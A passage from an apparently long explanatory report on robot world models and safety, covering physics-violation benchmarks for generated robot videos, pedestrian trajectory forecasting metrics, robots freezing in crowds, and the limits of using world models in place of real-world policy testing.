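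The wording of the instructions may have been the cause, as with π0.5's failures to lift objects. The collisions are more relevant to safety. The researchers counted violations of physical safety, such as the gripper hitting the table, in about 5% of tasks for both Octo and RT-1-X. A third system, RoboGen, had violations in 5 of the 11 tasks (45.5%) that the researchers evaluated by hand. They also note that robots trained on demonstrations don't automatically learn to handle delicate objects with care.

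### Newer tests of robot videos

Two benchmarks from November 2026 test in more detail whether generated robot videos obey physics. In both, the model receives a picture of the starting scene and a written instruction, then generates a video of the robot carrying out the instruction.

In *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled 761 generated videos for five kinds of physical violation. The table gives the percentage of each model's videos in which they found a violation.

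| Model | Object moves without contact | Object appears, duplicates or vanishes | Object passes through a solid | Robot's rigid parts bend | Object changes shape | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 19.7% | 12.6% | 10.5% | 73.8% | 23.7% | 28.1% |
| ABot-PhysWorld | 36.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% | 75.0% | 32.8% | 34.6% |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 43.2% | 15.9% | 11.4% | 91.7% | 29.4% | 38.3% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 44.8% | 30.4% | 21.6% | 55.6% | 46.7% | 39.8% |
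| Wan 2.2, 5B | 80.5% | 56.2% | 53.1% | 82.4% | 57.6% | 66.0% |

The first three models in the table were built for robots and other machines, and the last two for video in general.

The most common violation, a bent robot arm in the predicted video, may be the least important for planning, because the robot's controller has data on the arm's true shape and could ignore the error. The controller has no such data for checking the predicted motion of a cup. If the video shows the cup moving before the gripper touches it, the model has the cause of the movement wrong, and its prediction of where the cup ends up is unreliable.

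*WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 300 tasks. Its automatic judge passes or fails each video on six aspects of physics and on whether it follows the instruction. Kling 3.0 came first with an average of 6.60 out of 7, followed by MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.0.

All 13 models scored lowest on the same two aspects. One was contact, where typically an object rises while the gripper closes on empty space. The other was support and motion, where failures include objects that hover or fall too slowly. Even the three leading models failed on contact in 14% to 17% of videos, and Cosmos 3 failed in 42%.

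The judge also agreed with people least often on those two aspects, 69.5% of the time for contact and 65.8% for support and motion, in a test where guessing would give about 50%. Part of the apparent weakness could therefore come from the judge's errors. But human labelers in RoboProbe also found contact errors more often than vanishing objects or objects passing through solids, for every model tested, so two different methods point to contact as a real problem.

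The six best models in WorldPhy all scored lowest on pictures from a camera on the robot's wrist. Many robots rely on such a camera for the last few centimetres before a grasp, when an error in predicting contact does the most damage.

### Why benchmarks disagree

A model can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. People found fewer violations in Cosmos3 Nano's videos than in HunyuanVideo 1.5's, but WorldPhy's judge ranked HunyuanVideo 1.5 above Cosmos 3. The two comparisons used different tasks and judges, and perhaps different versions of Cosmos 3.

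The overall level of the scores varies even more between benchmarks. WorldModelBench, an older benchmark, checks 350 cases for five kinds of violation, such as objects breaking Newton's laws or falling the wrong way. Leading models score between 4.80 and 5.00 out of 5 for physics on it, according to the *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026). *Principia* (2026) tested six video generators, and none scored above 0.45 for physics, although all scored around 0.8 on benchmarks of visual quality. Both tests included Google's Veo, in slightly different versions.

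One explanation is that WorldModelBench has become too easy. It may also give high physics scores to videos in which hardly anything happens, since they have few chances to break a physical law. Kling 2.6 had a perfect physics score but only 1.59 out of 3 for following instructions.

The benchmarks also measure different things, but most check whether a video is plausible, while a robot needs to predict what will actually happen in the room it is in. If it pushes a glass towards the edge of a table, a video of the glass stopping just short and a video of it falling are both plausible, but at most one predicts the result correctly.

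Physics-IQ comes closer to testing forecasts. It compares generated videos with what happened in 396 scenes, each filmed from three viewpoints (*Cosmos 3*, 2026). *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) objects that the scores depend on the quality of the reference videos and how well they line up with the generated ones. It proposes using 40 controlled tasks to measure quantities in the generated video and compare them with physical criteria.

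Chu and colleagues also object to reference videos because the same instruction can be carried out correctly in many ways, so a valid video may look wrong beside the recording. This is true when the model receives only a sentence such as "put the apple in the bowl". The objection is weaker when the model receives the exact motor commands, which leave much less room for different outcomes. For a robot's planner, comparing predictions with real recordings of the same commands would be a fair test, and more useful than judging plausibility.

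Latent models such as RoboJEPA are largely missing from these comparisons, which all score video.

### From a benchmark score to a failure rate

The earlier calculation limited a robot that meets someone once a minute to one dangerous misprediction in 60 million encounters, or one in 60,000 with an independent protective layer. Even in the most lenient case, the limit was one in 1,000. On MiraBench, the best model wrongly predicted success for about one in eight of the actions that failed, and most of the motor-command models did so for more than three in four.

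The gap is very large, but it can't be measured by dividing one failure rate by the other. A benchmark percentage is the number of errors per 100 test videos, and every video in MiraBench's third level shows an action that is supposed to fail. A working robot might attempt such an action only occasionally.

To get from one to the other, an engineer would need several more figures. Suppose a robot lifts 60 objects an hour, one lift in 200 uses an action that would fail, and one in 100 of those failures could injure someone. If the world model misses 87.2% of them, as the larger DreamDojo models did, the rate of dangerous misses is

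60 × 0.005 × 0.01 × 0.872 ≈ 0.0026 per hour

or about one every 380 hours. To bring this down to 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of PL d, the robot's other protection could fail in at most one of every 2,600 such cases. With a model that misses only 12.8%, as Wan 2.1 did, the figure would be one in 380.

Every number in this example is invented except the two benchmark scores and the PL d limit. The invented numbers could easily matter more than the choice of model, since going from the worst model to the best changes the result by only a factor of seven.

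A prediction can also score well despite a harmful error, since a plausible video may leave out the child who is about to reach for the cup. The categories in these benchmarks mostly concern robots and objects, and separate tests measure how well models forecast human movement.

#### Judges are too inaccurate to measure rare errors

Even a benchmark with the right tasks would have a measurement problem. Yang, Ni and colleagues ran their five automatic checks on 130 videos of real robots. Each check wrongly flagged between 8% and 18% of the videos, even though real robots can't break the laws of physics.

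If a check wrongly flags 12% of correct videos, a perfect world model would appear to have a 12% error rate, and a model that errs once in 1,000 videos would appear to have a rate of about 12.1%. A model that errs once in 60,000 videos would be indistinguishable from the perfect one. Judges that agree with people 85% of the time can still rank models whose error rates are 20% and 60%, but they can't certify a rate thousands of times lower.

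People are more reliable, but not reliable enough to solve the problem. Before discussion, RoboProbe's two annotators disagreed on 5% to 14% of videos, depending on the type of violation. Under the zero-failure rule, supporting a claim of one error in 60,000 would require 180,000 videos without an error. At one minute per video, a person would need 3,000 hours to check them once.

Comparing predictions with measurements from a real robot would avoid some of this, because sensors would record where the cup went and nobody would have to judge a video. But it would take just as many trials, each with a real robot and a real cup.

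### Whether any benchmark is good enough for approval

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to assess a world model for safety-critical use. They point out that leading models still fail at basic physical consistency, and that a model with high scores can have weaknesses that appear only when conditions change. They want regulators to keep requiring rigorous field tests until better methods exist.

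Co-author Fei-Fei Li is the chief executive of World Labs, which develops world models, so she has little commercial reason to exaggerate their faults. However, the brief recommends public funding for data and testing, which could benefit developers.

The brief appeared in July 2026, before RoboProbe and WorldPhy. Both benchmarks improve on older ones by showing where a model goes wrong, which helps developers fix faults. RoboProbe can usually locate the violation to within a few frames. But neither benchmark measures how often a wrong prediction would injure someone, so the brief's conclusion still holds.

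The best evidence in the models' favor is how quickly they are improving. Zhang and colleagues themselves note that some newer models keep a scene consistent for longer than early ones did. RoboProbe's human labelers found contact errors in 43.2% of videos from Cosmos 2.5 and 19.7% of videos from Cosmos3 Nano, whose technical paper came out about seven months later. The newer model also did better on each of the other four types of violation. The three leading models in WorldPhy passed about 94% of all checks, according to its judge.

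Optimism bias may also be fixable. Yang, Shen and colleagues recommend training on recordings of failures and on pairs of actions that start from the same scene but end differently, but they haven't tested either remedy. If missing data is the main cause, a developer could produce much of it by letting robots drop soft objects in an empty room.

Contact errors would have to halve about 14 more times to fall from 19.7% to one in 60,000. The comparison between the two Cosmos versions is too limited a basis for predicting how long that would take, because the researchers tested the newer version on 239 tasks and the older one on 132.

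## How accurately models predict what people will do

People are harder to predict than objects because their actions depend on intentions, which a robot's camera can't see. A cup on a table moves only if something pushes it, and physics then determines where it goes. A person standing beside the table could pick up the cup, walk away or stay put, and all three would fit what the camera has recorded so far. People also react to the robot. If it rolls towards someone in a corridor, that person may stop, step aside or hurry past, so the robot's own plan changes the outcome its model has to predict.

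A person's posture helps predict where they will go. In *Legs Over Arms*, Le, Song and Xiao (2026) gave a forecasting model the positions of people's joints as well as their past paths. Lower-body data reduced the average error by 13%, more than upper-body data did.

### Two likely paths and an average that nobody takes

Suppose a person walks out of a doorway into a corridor and is equally likely to turn left or right. Two seconds later, they will be 2 metres to the left of the door or 2 metres to the right.

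Developers often train a model to minimise the average squared error. If the model always predicts "left", its error is 0 half the time and 4 metres the other half, so the squared error averages (0 + 16) / 2 = 8. If it predicts the midpoint, the error is always 2 metres and the squared error is 4. Training therefore favours the midpoint, directly in front of the door, where the person never is. A robot that relied on this forecast would avoid the middle and pass on one side, where the person would be half the time.

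The usual remedy is a model that produces several forecasts, often six or 20, with a probability for each. Several forecasts help only if the robot can use more than one of them well, and they make the scores harder to interpret.

### How researchers score a forecast

Most studies treat a person as a point on the floor and use two measures. For one person and a forecast of T steps, they are

ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

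FDE = ‖p̂_T − p_T‖

Here pₜ is the person's true position at step t and p̂ₜ is the predicted one. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two over the whole forecast, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. Researchers then average each error over everyone in the test.

The miss rate is the share of people for whom no forecast ends close enough to the true position. The driving benchmark Argoverse 2 allows an error of up to 2 metres, while Waymo's benchmark uses a rectangle whose size depends on speed (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026, *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*). Two metres is lenient for a robot in a kitchen, since a forecast that is wrong by 1.9 metres counts as a hit.

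When a model produces k forecasts, researchers usually score only the one closest to what happened. In the doorway example, a model that predicts both "left" and "right" has a best-of-two error of zero, but a robot that has to act on one of those predictions will be wrong by 4 metres half the time. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) points out that nobody can identify the best forecast in advance, and scores the average of 20 forecasts instead.

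A model also scores better simply by making more guesses. In their survey *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues (2025) warn that a large number of guesses, k, can produce deceptively low errors, and they recommend reporting the error for a range of values of k. They also note that the leading models often differ by only a few centimetres, and that simple models that extend a person's path in a straight line can do surprisingly well.

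Best-of-k scores are more relevant if the planner avoids every predicted path, because it doesn't have to pick the right one. But each path it avoids leaves the robot less free space, and the robot can still collide with the person if they do something that none of the forecasts includes.

A model's score depends on which of its forecasts are selected. Knoche and colleagues selected six forecasts from one model in two ways. When they spread the forecasts out to cover more possible futures, the model missed 9.0% of road users, and the best forecast's final position was off by 1.33 metres on average. When they selected forecasts to minimise that error, it fell to 1.03 metres, but the miss rate rose to 12.0%.

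### Results for people on foot

*Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (Avineri, Gil and Aperstein, 2026) uses drone recordings of pedestrians near vehicles at one intersection in Aachen, Germany. Its model uses 1.6 seconds of observation to predict a pedestrian's path over the next 2.4 seconds.

JRDB, a set of recordings a robot made in pedestrian zones and buildings, is a common test for predicting what people near mobile robots will do. *PatchTraj* (2025) reports JRDB results for a single forecast. Le and colleagues tested six forecasts on JRDB and on three hours of new recordings, in which an operator steered a robot through crowded canteens and hallways. The table shows their results with joint data.

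| People in the test | Source | Length of forecast | Forecast scored | Average error (ADE) | Final error (FDE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians at one intersection | Avineri and colleagues | 2.4 s | Single | 0.18 m | 0.49 m |
| People around a robot, JRDB | *PatchTraj* | 4 s | Single | 0.68 m | 0.94 m |
| People around a robot, JRDB | Le and colleagues | 4 s | Best of six | 0.34 m | 0.57 m |
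| People around a robot, JRDB | Le and colleagues | 4 s | Most likely of six | 0.61 m | – |
| Crowded canteens and hallways | Le and colleagues | 4 s | Best of six | 1.02 m | 1.34 m |
| Crowded canteens and hallways | Le and colleagues | 4 s | Most likely of six | 1.60 m | – |
| All road users, Waymo benchmark | Knoche and colleagues | 8 s | Best of six | – | 1.03 m |

On JRDB, a robot that acted on the most likely forecast would face an average error almost 80% higher than that of the best of six forecasts.

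Forecast errors in the canteens and hallways are about three times as large as on JRDB. Crowding probably explains part of the difference, but Le and colleagues also measured people's positions differently in the two datasets. For the new recordings, they estimated positions from camera images by assuming a flat floor, so some of the error may come from the measurements rather than the forecasts.

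Le and colleagues scored predictions only for people with a recorded path and at least part of the body in view. Someone who has just stepped out from behind a door has no recorded path, so these figures exclude one of the cases that matter most for safety.

ETH/UCY, another common test, consists of five outdoor scenes filmed from above. Models usually observe people for 3.2 seconds and predict the next 4.8, as in *AGMA* (2026). *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) describes a model for a robot's depth camera. On one of these scenes, its error averages 0.55 metres and is 0.85 metres at the end of the prediction. Prediction is easier from overhead than from the robot's own camera, where people block each other from view.

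All these forecasts extend further ahead than a protective stop requires. The robot in the earlier stopping example needed to predict only 0.53 to 1.03 seconds ahead. Errors over that time should be smaller, but the published averages don't show by how much. Those averages are more useful for judging whether a robot can plan a route around people.

#### Large errors behind a good average

A protective function needs few large errors, and a low average error doesn't guarantee that. Avineri and colleagues therefore also counted forecasts with an average error above 1 metre, a limit they chose themselves. They changed the training to penalise large errors more heavily, then added data on approaching vehicles and crossing areas. Together, these changes reduced the number of forecasts above the limit by about 57%, while the average error over all forecasts fell by only 12%, from 0.210 to 0.184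 metres. The result comes from a single intersection, and the researchers say it needs testing at other sites.

### Hands and arms

None of these results measures how well a model predicts the movement of a person's hands. Even Le and colleagues, who use joint positions as input, predict only where a person will be on the floor. If a worker stands still and reaches into a gripper's path, a forecast that the worker will stay in the same place has zero error, even though it misses the reach.

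A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels more than a metre in the 0.53 seconds that the example robot needs to stop. For an arm that works beside people, a useful score would measure the error in predicted hand position over about half a second, including reaches that the person starts after the forecast. Some researchers forecast the movement of individual joints, and a designer would need results of that kind for the same task and workplace, because forecasts of where a person will be on the floor don't show where their hands will be.

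### General video models

Researchers have tested general video models on scenes with pedestrians, but mainly for realism. In *PEDRA*, Appelle and Lynch (2025) had five models, including Wan 2.1 and HunyuanVideo, generate videos of about five seconds from starting images in the ETH/UCY pedestrian recordings. They then extracted the generated pedestrians' paths and compared their speeds, distances and collisions with those in the real recordings.

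The comparison covers the crowd as a whole, so a model could get a perfect score by predicting the right number of left turns, even if it was wrong about who would turn. But a robot needs to predict what the person in front of it will do.

Many of the generated people moved at natural speeds and kept to the pavements, but some merged, vanished or walked through each other. In a second test, where the models worked from written descriptions instead of pictures, between 2.7% and 9.9% of detections showed people within 10 centimetres of each other, compared with 1.2% in real data. Each video took two to eight minutes to generate on four processors, so a robot couldn't have used their predictions in time. All five models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

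*WorldLens* (2025) covers world models for driving. People rate the generated pedestrians from 1 to 10 for how real they look and how naturally they move. These ratings don't test forecasting either, because a generated pedestrian can look real and move naturally while going a different way from the actual person.

### Children, falls and crowds in the test data

Test recordings contain few of the events that most worry safety engineers, and the labels often make those events impossible to find. ETH/UCY labels consist only of positions, according to Finet and colleagues' survey. Those labels can't be used to calculate a separate error for any children in the recordings.

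Falls are so rare that they barely affect the average error. ETH/UCY contains 2,206 pedestrians, so if one of them fell and the forecast was wrong by 2 metres, the average would rise by less than a millimetre. The benchmark is also too small to demonstrate a low failure rate. Even if a model predicted all 2,206 paths well enough, the zero-failure rule would support only the claim that it fails for fewer than one person in about 735.

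Recordings with robots are often staged. *Trajectory Prediction for Heterogeneous Agents* (de Almeida, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used one and a half hours of THÖR-MAGNI, in which 30 participants in a mock-up of an industrial site carried boxes, buckets and large objects or walked around as visitors. The models were more accurate in most cases when given the person's role. But recordings of adults in assigned roles don't show how a four-year-old moves when chasing a ball.

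De Almeida and colleagues also found that neural networks lose their advantage when the data on a place is scarce or covers an unbalanced mix of people. A simpler method, which maps how fast and in which direction people usually move at each spot, often did better. This matters for a home robot, which starts with no recordings of the family it lives with.

Finet and colleagues write that data on truly dense crowds is still missing, partly for technical and ethical reasons. The ETH/UCY scenes whose density they report average between 0.15 and 0.39 people per square metre. A given error matters more in crowds because people are closer together. Across ten real datasets, Appelle and Lynch report an average distance of 1.18 metres between a moving pedestrian and the nearest moving neighbour, so an error of 1.60 metres, as in the canteens and hallways, can place someone on the wrong side of the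 person next to them.

### Assuming the worst possible movement

A designer can avoid predicting intentions by assuming a person might move in any direction at the highest plausible speed. After t seconds, someone with a top speed of v could be anywhere within a circle of radius v × t. If the robot always stops before that circle reaches it, the direction the person chooses doesn't matter. The separation-distance formula discussed earlier uses the same idea.

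This guarantees that the robot will have stopped before anyone can reach it, provided that the sensors detect everyone, the brakes work and nobody exceeds the assumed speed. It covers sudden turns, changes of mind and children who move slowly enough. Someone can still walk into the stopped robot.

The assumption's weak point is its speed limit, usually 1.6 metres per second, which covers a walking adult but not a running child or some falls. If we treat a 1.7-metre adult as a rigid rod toppling from the feet, the head moves sideways at up to about 2.7 metres per second. A designer can assume a higher speed, but the robot then has to keep further away from everyone.

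The circle also grows quickly. In the 0.53 seconds that the example robot needs to stop, a person can walk 0.85 metres. In four seconds, they can walk 6.4 metres, so the circle covers about 129 square metres, which is larger than most rooms. The worst-case assumption is therefore practical for deciding when to stop but nearly useless for planning a route several seconds ahead.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

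In the earlier example, a robot moving at 1 metre per second had to keep 1.28 metres away from people. A circle with that radius covers 5.1 square metres. If people were scattered at random at a density of 0.2 per square metre, the circle would be empty about 36% of the time. At 0.55 per square metre, it would be empty about 6% of the time, so the robot could rarely travel at 1 metre per second.

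Slowing to 0.25 metres per second would reduce the distance to about half a metre, if the stopping time falls in proportion to the speed. The circle would then be empty about two-thirds of the time, even in the denser crowd. The robot could make progress, but slowly and with frequent stops.

In the extreme case, which researchers call the freezing robot problem, the planner finds every path unsafe and the robot stays where it is. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one study in which performance became three times worse as crowd density rose from 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot stopped completely only at 0.55. The paper argues that creeping is a milder form of the same problem.

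Better forecasts of each person's path would have limited benefit. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that a robot could freeze even if it knew everyone's path exactly. If two people walk side by side towards a robot in a narrow corridor, their current paths leave no gap, so the robot stops. But they would probably move apart to let it through, as they would for another pedestrian, and a forecast that ignores the robot can't include the gap they would make.

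The proposed solution is to predict the movements of the robot and the people together, with each adjusting to the others. This requires data on how people respond to a moving robot, and such data is scarce. Le and colleagues note that the robot in the JRDB dataset often stands still. Finet and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that most leading models were better at continuing each person's own path than at capturing how people influence each other.

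Other methods need less knowledge of human behaviour. *Frozone* (2020) computes the zone where a robot is likely to freeze and steers around it. The paper reports fewer freezes than with earlier methods, but acknowledges that the method can't eliminate freezes without cooperation from people. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes a system that seeks this cooperation, using speech, movement and light touch to clear its path.

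Relying on cooperation introduces a new source of error. If one of the two people in the corridor is looking at a phone, the gap may never open, and the robot will already be closer than if it had assumed the worst case. A designer could use the cooperative forecast to choose the route and still let the worst-case rule trigger the stop. This would guard against the error, but the robot would still stop often in a crowd.

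## World models as substitutes for real-world testing

Real trials with robots are slow, and some would endanger people. Many developers therefore test a robot's policy, the network that chooses its movements, inside a world model. If the simulated results matched reality, a company could run thousands of trials overnight without anyone near a robot.

### How a simulated trial works

*Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. A trial starts with real camera pictures of a table and an instruction such as "fold the towel". The policy chooses the robot's movements for about the next second, and the world model predicts what the robot's three cameras would show. The policy then uses the predicted pictures in place of real ones to choose the next second of movement. After about 20 rounds, a person watches the generated video and decides whether the robot completed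 the task.

The researchers also run the policy on a real robot from the same starting scene. They do this for several policies and compare the simulated success rates with the real ones. Studies of this kind use three main measures:

- The Pearson correlation, r, describes how closely the pairs of success rates follow a straight line. A value of 1 is a perfect line, even if every simulated rate is too low.
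- The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) describes how serious the ranking mistakes are, and 0 means there are none. If two policies succeed in 60% and 70% of real trials and the simulator reverses them, the MMRV is 0.1.
- The mean absolute gap is the average difference between simulated and real success, in percentage points.

Some studies use an easier procedure. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) took the movements that six policies had made in 90 sessions each and had a world model generate the matching videos. The correlation with real success was 0.983. But the recorded movements include the policy's reactions to what really happened. If a robot drops a cup and reaches for it again, the second reach is a clue that the first attempt failed. This method can't replace real trials, because every video requires the recorded movements from a real trial.

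### How well simulated success matches real success

Google DeepMind ran one of the largest comparisons of simulated and real robot trials. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the Veo 2 video model on robot recordings and used it to test eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy for a two-armed robot. Each version attempted the same 80 combinations of scene and instruction in simulation and in reality, and people scored the eight-second simulated trials. The simulator ranked the versions accurately. Its success rates were lower than the real ones but rose roughly in line with them.

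The researchers also altered the scenes, for example by adding soft toys as distractions or an unfamiliar brush that the robot was told to move. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success the most and toys the least. The correlation was 0.86, but with only four kinds of change, a value that high could arise by chance. The study used more than 1,600 real trials.

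Guo and colleagues tested three policies on seven tasks. The table shows the average success rates across the tasks.

| Policy | Real robot | Ctrl-World | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 34% | 19% | −15 points |
| π0-FAST | 48% | 29% | −19 points |
| π0.5 | 76% | 49% | −27 points |

The simulated success rates put the three policies in the right order but are about 20 percentage points too low on average. The error varies by task. The policies closed a real laptop in 15%, 50% and 70% of trials, but in the world model they did so in 0%, 0% and 5%. Guo and colleagues report that the model is imprecise in simulating collisions, rotations and objects that slide away. It also sometimes fails to show a robot retrying after a failed attempt, which real robots often do.

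A simulated success rate that is lower than the real one doesn't provide a safety margin. A world model that simulates collisions inaccurately could underestimate how often a policy succeeds and still miss cases where the robot's arm would hit someone.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, tested Ctrl-World on different data and found the opposite error. They trained five policies of varying skill and compared their success rates in two world models with those in RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator. Ctrl-World's results correlated strongly with RoboTwin's, and those from Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict 2.5 correlated less strongly. Both world models overestimated success rates, possibly because they had learned too much from recordings of successful attempts. Correcting for Ctrl-World's error in the first study would therefore have made its results less accurate in the second.

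Realistic video is also a poor guide to whether a model is useful. Shang and colleagues combined 16 measures of video quality into one score for each of 14 world models. The score had a correlation of 0.825 with people's ratings but only 0.360 with how often robots succeeded when the model planned their actions.

*DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also proposes using its model to evaluate policies. The model was trained on about 44,000 hours of first-person video of people, then trained further on the target robot. It generates almost 11 frames a second and can run for more than a minute, much longer than the eight-second trials in the Veo study. Gao and colleagues hope that the variety of human activity in the videos will make the model respond better to unusual actions than models trained on expert robot demonstrations. But in MiraBench, discussed earlier, DreamDojo showed the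 failure in fewer than half the cases where an action should have failed, so as an evaluator it would probably count many failed attempts as successes.

#### Small samples and conventional simulators

The real success rates in these studies are uncertain. *PlayWorld* (2026) used 20 real trials per policy, and a policy with a true success rate of 70% will usually score between 50% and 90% in 20 trials. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) used five real trials per policy and task, so a single trial changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. Both world models it tested made the tasks easier than they were in reality. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), which used 20 starting positions for each of four tasks, also found slightly higher scores in simulation.

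Researchers can run far more trials if they use a conventional simulator as the reference. *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight policies from the same 300 starting positions in its world model and in the LIBERO simulator. *DreamTrue* (2026) replayed 240 action sequences from four policies and compared the results with RoboTwin's.

| Study | Reference | Policies | Trials | Correlation | Error in simulated success |
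|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | Real robot | 8 | 80 per policy | Strong | Too low |
| Guo and colleagues | Real robot | 3 | 7 tasks | Same order on average | 20 points too low |
| *PlayWorld* | Real robot | Several | 20 real and 50 simulated per policy | 0.88 | – |
| Shang and colleagues | RoboTwin | 5 | – | Strong for one model, weaker for the other | Too high |
| *PrimeSim* | LIBERO | 8 | 300 per policy | 0.99 | 2.8 points on average |
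| *DreamTrue* | RoboTwin | 4 | 240 in total | 0.94 (ranks only) | 7.1 points on average |

*PrimeSim* reports the closest match, which is between a world model and another simulator, LIBERO. This shows that a world model can learn how LIBERO behaves, but objects on a real table may behave differently.

Changes in training can improve the match between simulated and real results. *DreamTrue* reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points. Its baseline model often showed a completed task after a failed grasp, and the line fitted to that model's results assigns a success rate of almost 9% to a policy that never succeeds. *Physical Canvas* (2026) compared simulated and real success for three policies on four tasks. Extra training on the state of the scene raised the average correlation from 0.60 to 0.89.

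### Why a perfect ranking can hide a tenfold error

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) says an evaluator should preserve the policies' ranking, success, and risk profile. Its main measure, a correlation, tests the ranking best, success only partly, and the risk of rare injuries hardly at all.

A developer choosing the better of two versions needs only a correct ranking, but a high correlation does not guarantee one. *PrimeSim* also tested a version of the Wan 2.2 video model, whose results had a correlation of 0.91 with the reference. The best policy succeeded in 85% of the reference trials, but the model gave it a score of 66.7%, lower than the scores it gave two weaker policies.

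Estimating a success rate is harder because the simulated percentage itself has to be right, and estimating a rare injury rate is harder still. Suppose three policies cause dangerous contacts with people at the real rates below, and nine out of ten of these contacts happen when someone reaches in from behind a shelf. If the world model never generates that situation, its estimates will be a tenth of the real rates. The last two columns assume 1,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year.

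| Policy | Real rate per hour | Simulated rate per hour | Real contacts per year | Predicted contacts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 20 | 2 |
| B | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 40 | 4 |
| C | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 80 | 8 |

The ranking is perfect and the correlation is exactly 1, because dividing every rate by the same number doesn't affect either. The manufacturer would correctly choose policy A, but it would also conclude that A meets a target of 10⁻⁶ per hour when A's real rate is five times the target.

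Comparing success rates wouldn't reveal the error either. If the robot attempts 60 tasks an hour, policy A causes one dangerous contact in 12 million attempts. *PrimeSim*'s average error of 2.8 percentage points equals one attempt in 36, more than 300,000 times policy A's rate of dangerous contact.

More simulated trials would not help either. If 1,000 copies of a world model ran at real-time speed, they would complete 3 million hours in 125 days, enough under the zero-failure rule to support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. But none of those hours would include a person reaching in from behind the shelf, so the claim would apply only to the simulation.

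### Training and testing in the same model

Developers also use world models to train policies. If they then test the policy in the same model, an error in the model can affect both the training and the score. In the skidding example above from Zhang and colleagues, a car that had learned to drive too fast in the rain would also pass its tests, because the tests would understate the risk just as the training did.

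We can put numbers on this with the formula for the highest speed at which a car can take a flat bend:

v_max = √(μgr)

Here μ is the friction between the tyres and the road, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and r is the radius of the bend. Suppose the real friction on a wet road is 0.4 and the radius is 50 metres. The car can then take the bend at up to 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h. If the world model behaves as if the friction were 0.6, the simulated limit is about 62 km/h.

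A policy that learns to take the bend at 58 km/h will pass every simulated test but skid on the real road. A million more tests in the same model would give the same result. A second world model trained on the same recordings might share the error, but a few laps of a wet test track would reveal it.

Training a policy inside a world model, like planning with one, favours behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong. The model may therefore overrate that policy, even if it accurately evaluates policies trained elsewhere.

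One way to avoid this circularity is to test the policy in a different environment. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained policies in seven world models and tested them in RoboTwin. On a bell-ringing task, success rose from 44% before this training to between 48% and 75% after it. Training directly in RoboTwin raised success to 87%. The figures for all the trained policies are somewhat inflated because the paper reports the best result reached during training.

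Jin and colleagues also tested policies from two of the world models on a real robot that had to lift a bottle. The policies got 25% and 30% of the way through the task on average, compared with 10% without the extra training. The extra training helped somewhat, but the robots were still far from reliable. They ran only 10 to 20 real trials per condition and call their physical results preliminary.

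### Situations that engineers can't stage safely

The strongest argument for simulation is that some situations are too rare or dangerous to test in any other way. An engineer can't ask a child to run at a moving robot arm 1,000 times. Zhang and colleagues argue that public agencies buying self-driving shuttles or inspection drones have to check that they are safe in situations that can't easily be repeated in reality, and that simulation is often the only practical way to run enough tests.

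In the Veo study, Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to add hazards to pictures of a real table, then ran a robot policy in simulation, starting from the edited pictures. When the instruction was to grab a red block quickly, the simulated gripper touched a person's hand. In another trial, the simulated robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The researchers recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

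Simulation is more convincing here because engineers can check each failure it finds. If the real robot doesn't repeat the behaviour, they lose only some time. A simulation that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, because the model may be unable to generate the situation that causes one. The two examples also don't show how often the simulator misses dangerous behaviour.

Car companies use simulation for similar reasons. Waymo calls it one of three pillars of how it shows that its cars are safe. In one example, its world model starts from a real drive and generates the rest of an encounter with a wrong-way vehicle. A spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the model lets Waymo explore situations its cars have never encountered and will help it expand safely to new places. Huawei also generates driving scenarios too rare to collect enough real examples of, according to CNA's *How AI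 ‘world models’ are helping robots learn to adapt*.

Waymo says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds before it encounters rare situations on public roads. But The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation. The public therefore can't tell how closely the simulated situations match real ones.

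#### Combining simulation with real frequencies

Simulation can contribute to an estimate of an injury rate if engineers divide the problem into situations:

hazard rate = sum over all situations of (frequency per hour × probability of a dangerous outcome)

The frequency has to come from real life, while a simulation can estimate the probability. Suppose a child runs up to a home robot once every 1,000 hours. In 10,000 simulated versions of this event, the arm hits the child in 200, or 2%. The contribution to the hazard rate is

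0.001 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

This is 20 times the target of 10⁻⁶, so the designer knows the robot needs more protection. In real homes, the first such accident would happen after 50,000 hours on average, and it would hurt a child.
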